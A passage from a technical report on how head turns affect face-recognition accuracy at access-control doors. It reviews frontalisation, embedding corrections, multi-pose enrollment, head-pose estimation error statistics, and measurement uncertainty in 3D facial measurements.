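Every treatment reduced accuracy, and NextFace brought FaceNet's accuracy close to the 17% expected from guessing. The treated pictures looked cleaner, but CFR-GAN blurred skin textures so much that faces resembled one another, and NextFace sometimes warped faces.

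Treatment helped when Norman and Farid applied it only to lineups that had already failed. CFR-GAN followed by CodeFormer repaired 31.9% of ArcFace's failures and 42.1% of FaceNet's. The operator of a working system doesn't know which answers are wrong, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict failures. It found about half of them, and 91.6% of the lineups it flagged were failures. Treatment repaired 221 of the 3,178 failures the classifier caught and spoiled 31 of the 292 successes it flagged by mistake, a net gain of 190 lineups. That is about 0.4 percentage points if these counts come from the 48,965 images held back for the final evaluation, as their size suggests. The paper's headline figure for selective treatment with ArcFace, 92.8%, is much better, but it equals the result of repairing 31.9% of all failures, which requires knowing them in advance.

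This was a lineup test without a threshold, and it did not separate turned faces from frontal ones. Still, frontalising also made results worse in two tests that compared frontal with profile pictures. Cao and colleagues frontalised the profiles with a different program, and the equal error rate rose from 8.4% to 14.4%. *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* (Mesec and Jović, 2025) reports that accuracy fell from 97.9% to 85.2% with a frontaliser called FFWM.

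Yet frontalisation has produced large gains in published research. On Multi-PIE, the studio collection, an older recognition network identified 5.5% of people in full profile on its own and 93.2% with FFWM. Mesec and Jović suspect that such frontalisers are overfitted to Multi-PIE, because they were trained on photographs of 200 people taken in the same studio with the same cameras and lighting. This seems the most likely explanation, and it means that a supplier's frontalisation results are weak evidence unless they come from cameras and people not used in training.

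The extra program increased processing time in their test from 5 to 11 milliseconds, which hardly matters at a door. Invented detail is a more serious problem. If a frontaliser makes the hidden half of every face look typical, pictures of different people may become more alike. None of these three studies measured the FMR of frontalised pictures at a fixed threshold.

### Inside the network: correcting the embedding

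The learned correction that Cao and colleagues added to profile embeddings in 2018, called DREAM (Deep Residual EquivAriant Mapping), works as follows:

1. An ordinary network computes the embedding x of the new picture.
2. A small second network, with two layers, computes a correction r(x) from that embedding.
3. Separate software locates 21 landmarks, fits a three-dimensional head model to them, and converts the resulting yaw angle into a number g between 0 and 1, the *gate*.
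4. The system adds the correction in proportion to the gate:

x′ = x + g · r(x)

They trained the second network on pairs of frontal and profile pictures of the same person, minimising the squared distance between the corrected profile embedding and the frontal one.

The toy profile embedding x = 0.6a + 0.8p, with identity part a and pose part p, gave the genuine pair a score of 0.60 and the two strangers 0.64. A perfect correction subtracts 0.8p and leaves only the identity part, so the genuine pair scores 1 and the strangers 0. If the software underestimates the yaw and applies half the correction, the scores are 0.83 and 0.31. If it mistakes a frontal face for a profile and subtracts 0.8p from a, that person's score against their own frontal reference falls from 1 to 0.78. Real profiles have also lost some identity information, which no correction can restore.

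DREAM lowered the equal error rate for frontal-profile pairs from 8.40% to 7.03% with one network and from 7.89% to 6.02% with a larger one. For the smaller network, it added 0.3% to the number of parameters and 1.6% to the computing time. In a separate test, applying the full correction to every face gave an equal error rate of 9.31%, against 8.45% when the gate scaled the correction by yaw. The paper describes the gate as rising from 0 for a frontal face to 1 for a profile, but the printed formula, σ(4y/π − 1) with yaw y in radians and σ the logistic function, gives 0.27 at 0 degrees, 0.50 at 45 and 0.73 at 90.

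The new error comes from the landmarks and the yaw estimate. Cao and colleagues report that 20% noise in the yaw raised the equal error rate by no more than 2%. They presumably mean 2% of its value, since a rise of two percentage points would have erased the improvement, and they say the result still beat the baselines. DREAM also ignores pitch, so it doesn't help when a camera is mounted too high.

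Stanishev, Lu and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization*, filled that gap with a gate that uses the full output of a pose-estimation network, including pitch and roll, and scales each number in the correction separately. Accuracy rose from 92.75% to 93.83% on CPLFW, which pairs face images in different poses, and from 98.43% to 98.67% on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal and profile images of celebrities. The second gain is about 17 of 7,000 pairs and comes from training runs with a single random seed, so it could be chance.

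More than half of the gain on CPLFW came from adding synthetic profile pictures to the training data, before the correction was added. On CFP-FP, the plain network without any correction also beat the 97.60% quoted for a reproduction of DREAM. Better training since 2018 has apparently helped with profile faces more than the correction has.

Mesec and Jović change only the training. They reversed frontalisation by using a generator to turn nearly frontal pictures, about a fifth of the training set, into synthetic profiles. The resulting network reached 98.11% on CFP-FP, compared with 97.90% without these profiles, and identified 78.6% of people in full profile on Multi-PIE, compared with 70.0%. Recognition takes no longer than before and needs no pose estimate. But the method requires retraining the network, which the buyer of a finished door system usually cannot do, and then computing a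 new embedding for every stored reference.

KPRPE (keypoint relative position encoding) addresses a different weakness, faulty alignment. Kim, Su and colleagues (2024), in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, built it for the *vision transformer*, a network that divides a picture into small patches and repeatedly updates the description of each patch with information from the others. How much patch i takes from patch j depends on a number computed for every pair:

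e(i, j) = (q(i) · k(j) + b(i, j)) / √d

The vectors q and k describe what the patches contain, and d is the length of k. The term b(i, j) depends on position. In ordinary relative position encoding, it depends only on the distance and direction between the patches, so it stays the same when the face shifts or shrinks within the picture. KPRPE first calculates the position of patch i relative to each of the five landmarks used for alignment, which gives ten coordinates. A learned matrix turns these into a list of offsets, one for each possible displacement between patches, and the network uses the offset for the displacement from i to j. A patch beside the nose can therefore attend to the patch where the eye should be, even in a badly cropped picture.

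On unaligned CFP-FP pictures, KPRPE raised accuracy from 72.8% to 93.6%. On aligned pictures of the same people, it raised accuracy only from 96.1% to 96.6%, while an older position encoding that uses no landmarks reached 97.0%. KPRPE thus protects against the alignment failures that often accompany a turned head, but does little about the turn itself. With landmark detection included, the smaller of the two networks processed 1,085 pictures per second instead of 1,303.

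KPRPE still depends on a landmark detector, though less rigidly than alignment does. One misplaced landmark makes alignment shift or stretch the whole picture, whereas KPRPE uses each landmark separately in its calculation. Kim and colleagues found that realistic landmark errors reduced accuracy by about 1.5%. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a long-range system that uses KPRPE for this reason, and *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (2026) combines recognition and landmark location in one framework.

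### In the reference: enrolling several poses

The operator of an access control system can also photograph each person from several angles at enrollment. A probe image taken from the side can then be compared with a reference in a similar pose, so the network has to compensate for a smaller difference in pose.

In *Minimizing Number of Distinct Poses for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, Ung, Mantini and Shah (2025) asked how few angles are enough. They fine-tuned an ArcFace network on some of the pictures in M2FPA, a collection showing 229 people at up to 90 degrees of yaw and 30 degrees of pitch. The test was a search, in which they compared one probe from each of 67 other people with the stored pictures of all 67.

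Stored pictures at three angles seem to serve as well as pictures at nine, and a mirror image may replace one of the three. In a test with probes from the whole range of angles, storing one picture at each of nine yaw angles between −45 and 45 degrees gave 80.6% correct answers, while storing pictures at only −45, 0 and 45 degrees gave 82.1%. Using a frontal photograph, one at 45 degrees to one side, and a mirror image of the angled one gave 80.6% or 77.6%, depending on the side. One person changes the score by 1.5 percentage points in this test, so these results are practically the same.

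Storing more pictures of each person appears to help more than adding angles. With 15 pictures of each person from the same three yaw angles, accuracy was 91.0%, although the probes in that test seem to have covered a narrower range of pitch. Ung and colleagues did not test one frontal reference alone, so their comparison does not show how much the additional angles helped. An earlier experiment in the paper gives some indication. For probes near full profile on one side, the network found the right person in 12% of cases when the stored pictures were frontal, 67% when they showed the same side at 45 to 70 degrees, and 96% when they were also near profile. An ordinary system would probably do better than 12% with frontal pictures, because the researchers had fine-tuned this network only on near-profile pictures.

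Enrolment takes longer, and a passport gate cannot use this method if the passport's chip holds only one frontal photograph. The method can also increase false matches. If the door compares each probe with three references and accepts the highest score, an FMR of 0.1% per comparison can become as much as 0.3% per attempt. Side-view references may raise the rate further, since strangers in the same extreme pose tend to resemble each other. Ung and colleagues could not observe either effect because every probe in their test belonged to someone in the collection.

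The owner can raise the threshold to compensate, or average the embeddings into one reference. The system could also compare the probe only with the reference closest to it in pose. It would then make only one comparison, but it would have to estimate how far Maria has turned her head to choose the reference.

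## Estimating head pose and the error of the estimate

Frame selection, learned corrections and the choice among several references all depend on software that estimates how far the head has turned. In a recent comparison on two public test collections, the best programs were off by 2 to 4 degrees per angle on average, and pitch was usually the least accurate of the three. A door's owner cannot set a safety margin from this average, because it does not show constant offsets or large errors at steep angles.

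### Fitting a head model to landmarks

One way to estimate pose starts from the landmarks, whose positions in the picture depend on how the head is turned. The software takes a generic three-dimensional head on which the same landmarks have known positions, then searches for the rotation and shift that would make the camera see them where it found them. This is the *perspective-n-point* (PnP) problem, where n is the number of landmarks. Chang, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *FacePoseNet*, give the equation for each landmark, which amounts to:

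p ≃ A (R P + t)

Here P is the landmark's position on the model, R is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix, t is a shift, A describes the camera (its focal length and image centre), and p is the landmark's position in the picture. The sign ≃ means that the two sides agree after division by the distance from the camera. The software finds the R and t that bring the predicted positions closest to the detected ones, then calculates yaw, pitch and roll from R.

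The generic head causes error because nobody's face has exactly its shape. Suppose that the model's eyes are 64 mm apart and its nose tip is 30 mm in front of them. With a distant camera, a yaw of θ shifts the nose tip by 30 sin θ relative to the midpoint between the eyes and shrinks the distance between the eyes to 64 cos θ. The software can calculate the yaw from the ratio of the two, (30/64) tan θ. If Maria's nose tip is only 25 mm in front of her eyes, the calculated yaw is correct when she faces the camera, but it is 16.9 degrees when she has turned 20 and 35 when she has turned 40. A fit to 68 landmarks depends less on the position of the nose tip, but errors from face shape recur in every picture of the same person, so averaging over many frames does not remove them.

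### Estimating the angles directly

A neural network can also estimate the angles directly from the pixels, without landmarks. To train one, Chang and colleagues needed far more pictures with known poses than existed, so they ran a landmark detector on the celebrity pictures in VGGFace and used the poses derived from its landmarks as training labels. They recognised that their network might be no more accurate than those labels.

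Direct estimation needs no generic head, but the network must learn from its training pictures which direction counts as straight ahead. *ReVA-HPE* (Vasileiou, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reference direction is specific to the training data. One such network, trained on computer-generated heads, had an average yaw error of 4.9 degrees on one collection of real faces and 34.4 degrees on another.

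### What counts as zero

Yaw has a natural zero because faces are roughly symmetrical, but programs can measure it relative to different lines. In the PnP equation, the rotation is relative to the direction in which the camera points. If a person stands one metre in front of the camera and 30 cm to the side, and looks straight into the lens, their yaw is about 17 degrees by this definition. Relative to the line from their head to the lens, it is zero. The second definition describes the picture better, since the picture shows the face from the front.

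Pitch has no such symmetry, so the level posture has to be set by convention. One convention is the Frankfurt Horizon, a plane through the lower edge of the eye socket and the upper edge of the ear opening. In its tests of pose estimators, NIST found a systematic offset in the reference pitch angles for one set of pictures and raised all those angles by 10 degrees. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, suspect that whoever collected the pictures had used the Frankfurt Horizon. Before the correction, a perfect program whose zero matched the corrected angles would have appeared 10 degrees off on every picture.

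An offset like this is a *bias*, an error that stays the same from picture to picture. At a door, it shifts the whole range of accepted poses. If a program's pitch estimates are 10 degrees too high and the door accepts estimates from −15 to +15 degrees, it accepts heads whose true pitch is between −25 and +5 degrees.

The order of the rotations matters too. Turning a model head by a yaw of 30 degrees and a pitch of 20 gives a different orientation if the pitch comes first. Two programs can therefore both be correct when one reports an orientation as "yaw 30, pitch 20, roll 0" and the other reports it as "yaw 28.0, pitch 22.8, roll −11.2". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2024), the final draft of a standard for judging face pictures, says that pose estimation requires a specified coordinate system.

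Testers obtain true angles in several ways, each with its own errors. Biwi, the collection of head-turning videos used in the frame-selection test, includes a pose for every frame, based on depth-sensor recordings. For FaMoS, a collection of three-dimensional face recordings, Vasileiou and colleagues fitted a template of each person's head to every frame and used the resulting rotation. NIST knows the angles of some pictures from the way they were taken, while people estimated the angles of others by eye. Part of a reported error of 2 degrees may therefore come from error in the "true" angle.

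### What the mean absolute error hides

Most studies report the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of their direction. If eᵢ is the estimated angle minus the true angle in picture i, then for n pictures:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

Three hypothetical programs with the same MAE show how little we can learn from this number. Each program estimates yaw in ten pictures, eight of nearly frontal faces and two of faces turned 50 degrees.

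| Program | Errors on eight nearly frontal faces | Errors on two faces at 50° | MAE | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3° each | +3° each | 3° | +3° |
| B | four of +3°, four of −3° | +3° and −3° | 3° | 0° |
| C | four of +1°, four of −1° | −11° each | 3° | −2.2° |

A fixed correction of 3 degrees would make program A's estimates exact, but no fixed correction would improve program B's. Program C is the most accurate for nearly frontal faces, but it estimates 39 degrees for both of the faces turned 50 degrees, so a door that used it to refuse faces turned more than 40 degrees would accept them.

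A safety margin needs separate statistics for each interval of true pose, say 0 to 10 degrees, 10 to 20 and so on. For the n errors in one interval, the bias b and the standard deviation s are:

b = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

s = √[((e₁ − b)² + … + (eₙ − b)²) / (n − 1)]

The owner can subtract the bias if it is stable, and the standard deviation describes the scatter that remains. Intervals for left and right turns should be kept separate, because a program that pulls every estimate towards frontal has negative errors on one side and positive errors on the other, and these cancel in a pooled average.

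Setting the margin also requires an upper *quantile* of the error, such as the value that 95% of errors do not exceed. If errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an MAE of 2.5 degrees would mean that 95% of them were smaller than about 6 degrees. But real errors can be biased, and a misplaced landmark can produce a much larger error than a bell curve predicts. It is therefore safer to measure the quantile directly, using how far the estimate falls below the true angle. If 95% of faces turned 30 degrees get an estimate of at least 24 degrees, a system that accepts only estimates below 24 degrees will refuse about 95% of those faces.

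Undetected faces also make the average harder to interpret. NIST used to report the median absolute error, which hardly changes when a minority of the errors are enormous. In November 2023 it switched to the MAE and added a penalty for each face a program failed to detect. The new score ranks programs more fairly, but it is no longer purely an error in degrees. A door's owner should count missed faces separately, as failures to acquire.

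### Current accuracy

Vasileiou and colleagues developed ReVA-HPE, which estimates how far the head in a new picture has turned relative to an enrolment picture of the same person. Other software builds a three-dimensional avatar of the head from the single enrolment picture and renders it from 20 known directions, at five distances each. A neural network compares the new picture with each rendering and estimates the rotation between the two. Because the pose of every rendering is known, each comparison gives an estimate of the new pose. The method then averages the largest group of estimates that agree with one another.

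The team tested it on 15,654 pictures from Biwi and on pictures from one FaMoS camera, mounted below the face. They used the first picture of each recording for enrolment, whatever its pose. The table gives MAEs in degrees, with the mean taken over yaw, pitch and roll. 6DRepNet and SemiUHPE are neural networks that estimate the angles from the new picture alone.

| Method | Biwi: yaw | Biwi: pitch | Biwi: mean | FaMoS: yaw | FaMoS: pitch | FaMoS: mean |
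|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6DRepNet | 3.74 | 4.95 | 3.91 | 4.54 | 8.03 | 5.98 |
| SemiUHPE | 3.30 | 3.71 | 3.20 | 1.98 | 3.65 | 2.86 |
| Enrolment pose from one PnP fit | 2.27 | 4.19 | 3.29 | 9.32 | 35.08 | 20.01 |
| ReVA-HPE | 2.20 | 2.94 | 2.53 | 1.34 | 6.69 | 3.78 |
| Enrolment pose known | 1.60 | 1.92 | 2.08 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.95 |

The last row shows how much of the error comes from the enrolment reference. When the team supplied the true pose of the enrolment picture, the mean error fell by 18% on Biwi and by 48% on FaMoS. These shares are rough, because this variant compares the new picture with the enrolment picture itself instead of the renderings. Nearly all of the improvement on FaMoS was in pitch, where the error fell from 6.69 to 1.77 degrees, while yaw did not improve. The PnP row shows an extreme case of the same weakness. With the camera below the face, the fit gave the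 wrong pitch for the enrolment picture, which biased every later estimate for that person.

ReVA-HPE would usually have a better starting point at a door, since Maria's reference picture is frontal. Its mean error was 2.49 degrees on Biwi and 2.47 on FaMoS when the enrolment picture was within 15 degrees of frontal. When that picture was between 30 and 45 degrees from frontal, the errors were 4.85 and 10.04 degrees, and SemiUHPE did better on both collections. Speed is a more serious obstacle, because the full method took almost ten seconds per picture. A faster version took about a tenth of a second and had a mean error of 2.85 degrees on Biwi.

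Published errors also depend on how the tester prepares the pictures. TRG, another pose estimator, has a published error of 2.75 degrees on Biwi, but the team measured 5.15 degrees when they ran it with the same face detector as the other programs. A buyer can therefore expect a supplier's figure to change with the door's own camera and face detector.

Some suppliers report errors separately for different ranges of pose. VisionLabs' *Parameter Estimation Facility* documentation gives an average yaw error of 2.7 degrees for faces within 45 degrees of frontal and 4.6 degrees beyond that; the corresponding pitch errors are 3.0 and 4.8 degrees. This confirms that errors grow with the angle, but almost every pose that matters at a door falls into the first range. The figures are also averages, so the owner would still have to measure bias, scatter and quantiles.

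An error of 2 or 3 degrees matters more when the limit on head pose is stricter. According to Gentric (2021), of the biometrics company IDEMIA, document photographs may have at most 5 degrees of yaw, 5 of pitch and 8 of roll. An average error of 2.5 degrees is half of that yaw limit. The same error matters much less for a door that accepts 20 degrees.

### From angles to a quality value in OFIQ

OFIQ, the open-source program for which Kurz and colleagues validated pose thresholds, is the reference implementation of ISO/IEC's standard for face image quality. It finds the face and estimates the three angles with a neural network trained on 300W-LP, a collection of photographs in which software has rotated the faces to create steeper poses. It then converts each angle into a whole number from 0 to 100, with higher values for a head closer to frontal. Separate values are useful because, as Grimmer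 and colleagues point out, a single overall quality score does not show what is wrong with a picture. If only the yaw value were low, for example, the door could display a prompt for Maria to turn her head.

The standard prescribes the conversion from angle to quality value in its clause on head pose. The conversion matters to anyone who sets a limit on the quality value instead of the angle. Suppose, for illustration, that the value for an angle θ were 100 cos² θ, rounded to a whole number. Every angle up to 4 degrees would then score 100, while 20 degrees would score 88, 30 degrees 75 and 45 degrees 50. One point would cover 4 degrees near frontal but only about half a degree at 45 degrees. The value would also be the same for left and right turns of the same size, so nobody could detect a bias from it. An owner who wants to measure pose error should store the angles themselves.

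A program can closely match OFIQ's values and still get the angles wrong. eu-LISA's *OFIQ*, a list of answers from the EU agency that runs large border databases, explains that the conformance test compares a program's quality values with target values for a set of pictures and allows a difference of 1, so a program can pass by reproducing OFIQ's errors. In NIST's tests of 36 programs, OFIQ's pitch estimates ranked 4th on one set of pictures and 34th on another, partly because of errors in face detection.

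The standard sets no thresholds and makes the pose values optional for probes. A door's owner therefore has to choose a limit and check it again when the software changes. Owners who use OFIQ will soon have to recheck their limit, because its developers are upgrading the head-pose evaluation for version 2, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*.

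### When an error in the estimate affects the match

An error in estimated pose affects the match only if the system uses the estimate to align the picture, to correct the picture or its embedding, to choose a reference, or to accept or refuse the picture. Many systems do none of these. If Maria turns her head by 20 degrees and a program only records 25 degrees in a log, the error doesn't change the picture, the embedding or the match score, though the turn itself may lower the score. But the error misleads an owner who uses the log to work out at which angles the door's system fails.

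Alignment can have a large effect on recognition. Chang and colleagues kept the recognition network the same and changed only the alignment method. On IJB-B, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, the system accepted 83.2% of genuine comparisons with their pose network and between 54.8% and 78.5% with each of six landmark detectors. The detectors that did best on a standard landmark test did not always give the best recognition. The ordinary alignment at Maria's door uses five landmarks and no estimated angles, so errors in landmark position affect her score but errors in estimated yaw do not.

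If the door system uses estimated yaw to decide which pictures to accept, both the bias and the scatter of the estimates affect how many it wrongly accepts. Suppose it accepts pictures with an estimated yaw of up to 20 degrees, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If the errors average zero, it will accept about 5% of pictures in which the head is turned 25 degrees. If the program underestimates yaw by an average of 3 degrees, it will accept about 25% of them.

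Frame selection adds to the problem because each new frame is another chance for the program to underestimate the turn. If the head is turned 25 degrees and the errors are unbiased and independent, the chance that at least one frame passes rises from 5% with one frame to 39% with ten. Errors in successive frames of the same face are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure is probably lower. But the frames that pass are the ones in which the program underestimated the turn the most, and an error rate measured on randomly chosen frames would not show this.

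## Measurement error in facial features as the head turns

When the head turns, facial measurements shift from their frontal values and may also scatter more from one picture to the next. Repeated pictures at one head angle reveal the scatter but not the shift, because the shift is the same in all of them. Both errors affect distances between landmarks, which have a true value in millimetres, and embeddings, which have no true value.

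### Bias, random error and influence quantities

Suppose a camera photographs Maria ten times in a minute while she looks straight at it, and software measures the distance between her eyes in each picture. *Repeatability* is how closely the ten results agree when the person, camera, pose and lighting stay the same. *Random error* is the part of the error that varies unpredictably between pictures. Averaging the measurements from n pictures with independent random errors divides the random error by √n, but it does not reduce bias, the part of the error that is the same in every picture.

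An *influence quantity* is anything that changes the result of a measurement, other than the quantity being measured. Examples are brightness, focus, motion blur and distance from the camera. Head pose is an influence quantity for a program that measures the distance between the eyes, but it is the measured quantity for a pose estimator.

The measurement error caused by head pose can look like bias or random error, depending on whether the pose stays constant. If the camera hangs too high, an employee looks up at it from the same angle every morning, which causes a bias. If she turns her head differently each day, the error looks random in a month of records. A repeatability figure therefore means little without the pose at which it was measured.

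The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the international reference, distinguishes two ways of evaluating uncertainty. A *Type A* evaluation uses statistics from repeated measurements, such as the standard deviation of Maria's ten results. A *Type B* evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a data sheet or a calibration certificate. For example, an installer may know only that a camera's tilt is within 3 degrees of level. If every error between −a and a is equally likely, the average squared error is a²/3, so the uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, is a/√3, or 1.7 degrees when a is 3 degrees. A Type B evaluation can include a constant error that repeated measurements would never reveal, but only if someone has thought of that error.

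### How a turn changes a measured distance

By the earlier formula for yaw, a landmark appears at x cos θ + z sin θ, where x is its frontal position and z its depth. Subtracting the positions of two landmarks gives the horizontal distance between them in the picture:

d(θ) = (x₂ − x₁) cos θ + (z₂ − z₁) sin θ

If both landmarks have the same depth, the second term is zero and the distance shrinks in proportion to cos θ. Otherwise, the second term can lengthen or shorten the distance. The table shows both effects for a head with eyes 64 mm apart and a nose tip midway between them and 30 mm in front.

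| Yaw | Eye to eye | Nose tip to one eye | Nose tip to the other eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 64.0 mm | 32.0 mm | 32.0 mm |
| 10° | 63.0 mm | 36.7 mm | 26.3 mm |
| 20° | 60.1 mm | 40.3 mm | 19.8 mm |
| 30° | 55.4 mm | 42.7 mm | 12.7 mm |

At 10 degrees, the measured distance between the eyes shrinks by only 1.5%, but one of the distances to the nose shrinks by 18%. For small turns, the change caused by differences in depth between landmarks grows in proportion to the angle, while foreshortening grows with the square of the angle. Small turns therefore mainly affect distances between landmarks at different depths.

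The same geometry determines how much an error in the estimated angle matters. *Modeling Uncertainty Propagation in 3D Morphable Models* (Shukla, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a paper on computer models of bodies and faces, describes the displacement of a point as a small angle times the point's distance from the centre of rotation. On the example head, a one-degree error near frontal shifts the nose tip by about 0.5 mm relative to the eyes but changes the distance between the eyes by only 0.01 mm.

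### Correcting the distance with an assumed depth

Software can undo the effect of a turn if it knows the angle and the depth of each landmark. For yaw alone, solving the equation for the frontal position X gives:

X = (x − Z sin θ) / cos θ

Here x is the landmark's position in the picture and Z is its assumed depth. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version for all three angles in *FaceKit*, a toolkit that measures faces in photographs of patients with rare genetic diseases. They compared four ways of handling depth: correcting only roll, treating the face as flat (Z = 0), using a table of average depths for 478 landmarks, and using the depths that the landmark detector estimates from each picture.

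They measured the remaining landmark error on synthetic faces with known depths, as a percentage of the width of the face between the cheekbones. At a pitch of 25 degrees, the error was 4.82% without the depth correction, 5.06% with the flat face and 0.00% with the table. At a combined yaw and pitch of 20 degrees, the errors were 6.12%, 5.81% and 0.35%.

The formula shows why the flat-face assumption fails. The software sets Z to zero and calculates x / cos θ. For a feature with true depth Z, this equals X + Z tan θ. The correction undoes the shrinkage but increases the displacement caused by depth from Z sin θ to Z tan θ. The total error can therefore be larger than before the correction, as in the pitch test.

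The 0.00% error is a best case because it requires the table's depths to match those of the synthetic faces. If Maria's nose tip is 5 mm less prominent than the table's value, the correction misplaces it by 1.8 mm at a yaw of 20 degrees. This bias differs from person to person, as does the bias from using a generic head in pose estimation.

Chen and colleagues also tested the four treatments on 4,559 real photographs. They calculated how strongly the measurements correlated with pitch, which a good correction should reduce. They also calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation that comes from differences between people rather than between pictures of the same person. The table gives averages over 13 measurements.

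| Depth used | Correlation with pitch | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (roll corrected) | 0.425 | 0.370 |
| Flat face | 0.422 | 0.377 |
| Table of averages | 0.303 | 0.391 |
| Estimated from each picture | 0.280 | 0.322 |

Depths estimated from each picture removed slightly more of the effect of pitch than the table did, but repeated pictures of the same patient agreed less well than with no depth correction. The estimates reduced bias but added random error. A test that measured only the average effect of pose would have ranked this method first.

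The low intraclass correlations may overstate the software's measurement error, because many patients were children whose faces may have grown between pictures. The test on real faces also gives little information about large sideways turns, because the photographs were mostly close to frontal and the measurements hardly correlated with yaw even before correction.

In another test, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of resolution by shrinking the same pictures and measuring them again. In standard deviations of the differences between people, the median shift was 0.06 at 128 pixels and 0.23 at 64 pixels. They describe the effect below 128 pixels as a systematic offset as well as added noise. If Maria stands too far from the camera, averaging more small pictures of her will therefore not remove the whole error.

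### Measuring the face in three dimensions

The three-dimensional distance between two points on the skull stays the same when the head turns. Two cameras that photograph the face from different directions can locate landmarks in three dimensions. This avoids foreshortening, but the software must still find the landmarks correctly.

Zappa, Testa and colleagues (2013) tested how turning the head affects measurement error in facial features in *Uncertainty of 3D facial features measurements and its effects on personal identification*. They photographed 117 volunteers with three pairs of cameras, placed at 0, 5 and 10 degrees to the side. Each person held their head at 0, 10 and 20 degrees while the cameras took nine sets of pictures, five seconds apart. Motion blur made all but five sets unusable, though the paper also mentions nine when calculating the variances. A statistical face model found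 58 landmarks in each picture, and the software combined the two views into a three-dimensional mask.

To measure repeatability, the team aligned each person's masks, calculated the variance of every landmark and averaged it over all volunteers. They weighted each landmark in inverse proportion to its variance. The average weights were 1.87 for the eyes, 1.10 for the nose, 0.96 for the eyebrows, 0.51 for the mouth and 0.23 for the jaw. Jaw landmarks therefore had roughly eight times the variance of eye landmarks. The mouth moves with expression, and the jaw has no clear edge in the image. Near the ear, the jaw also curves away from the camera, so a small image error becomes a large depth error.

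The team then compared a new mask of each person with all 117 stored masks and chose the closest. The system chose the wrong person in 23.7% of cases without weights and 3.8% with them. When the volunteers turned their heads by 10 degrees, the weighted error rose to 9.0%, so even three-dimensional measurement was sensitive to a small turn. The gain from weighting is probably overstated, since the weights came from repeated pictures of the same people.

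Repeating the measurement corrected many of the errors. Over four trials with frontal pictures, the system recognised 102 people every time, 12 three times, two twice and one only once. If the errors were independent, about one person would have failed at least two trials, but three did. The difference is too small to show whether some people have a persistent bias.

Zappa and colleagues simulated an access-control test by treating 90 volunteers as authorised and the other 27 as impostors. The system accepted a person if the weighted average squared distance to the closest of the 90 stored masks was below a limit.

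| Limit | Impostors accepted | Authorised people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm² | 0% | 22.7% |
| 2.5 mm² | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| 3 mm² | 4.6% | 12.0% |
| 3.5 mm² | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 4 mm² | 13.9% | 5.6% |

A limit of 4 mm² corresponds to a typical landmark distance of 2 mm, so errors of a millimetre or two can affect whether the door opens. The table comes from a search, in which an impostor has 90 chances of a false match. The rate would be lower at a door with badges. The 0% is based on 108 attempts by 27 people. The test apparently used frontal pictures, so it does not show how a turned head changes these rates.

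Betta, Capriglione and colleagues (2017), a team that included Zappa, used the same arrangement of cameras and 117 volunteers to compare influence quantities in *Metrological characterization of 3D biometric face recognition systems in actual operating conditions*. They changed brightness, focus and motion blur by filtering stored pictures, and used real pictures of heads turned by 10 and 20 degrees. For each influence quantity, they compared the altered masks with the same person's reference. Their score measures the difference between two masks, so it would ideally be zero. From the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores, they calculated the uncertainty:

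u = √(m²/3 + s²)

The second term is a Type A estimate of scatter. The first term has the same form as the Type B estimate for an error that may lie anywhere between −m and m. However, a score built from squared differences cannot be negative, so this error is always in the same direction.

The first term makes a large difference. For ordinary repeated pictures from the frontal cameras, m was 0.140, s was 0.006 and u was 0.080. Scatter alone would have given an uncertainty about 13 times smaller.

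Head angle contributed the most uncertainty of the four influence quantities, and brightness the least. This ranking depends on the ranges the team chose, since a smaller turn or a stronger change in brightness could reverse it. The head angles were approximate because the volunteers turned by looking at a marked point.

Betta and colleagues then converted each score and its uncertainty into a probability for each stored person and considered only people whose probability exceeded a threshold. The table shows the results for the frontal cameras.

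| Probability threshold | Correct person | Wrong person | Nobody above threshold | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84.7% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 3.3% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.7 | 77.7% | 0.3% | 21.8% | 0.2% |

A stricter threshold turned most wrong identifications into refusals, which is usually the better outcome at a door. These rates cover dark, blurred and unfocused pictures as well as turned heads, so they do not apply to any particular head angle.

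### Why an embedding has no true value

A ruler can be used to check the distance between two facial landmarks, but an embedding coordinate has no unit or physical quantity to check it against. Its value depends on how training happened to arrange the network. Applying the same rotation to all embeddings could change every coordinate without changing any match score, so a coordinate's error can't be stated on its own. In practice, one can instead choose a reference value, such as the average embedding of the same person's frontal pictures, and measure how far the embeddings of other pictures are from it.

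According to *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025), a good network should produce nearly the same embedding for the same person when some attribute of the face changes. Real networks fall short. *Reconstruction-Based Disentanglement for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (2017) plots embeddings from an older network, and those of one man's 45-degree view overlap those of other people's frontal views. *PoseFace* (2021) plots 40 frontal and 40 profile pictures per person and finds that ArcFace groups the two poses less tightly than its own method does. Both plots reduce the embeddings to two dimensions, so they illustrate a shift but cannot measure it.

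Repeated captures are the most direct way to estimate the scatter. The software computes an embedding for each of several pictures of one person at one pose and compares the embeddings. Their spread includes the effects of camera noise, small movements and expression, but only as far as these vary between the pictures, so pictures taken five seconds apart don't measure the effect of a new haircut or evening light.

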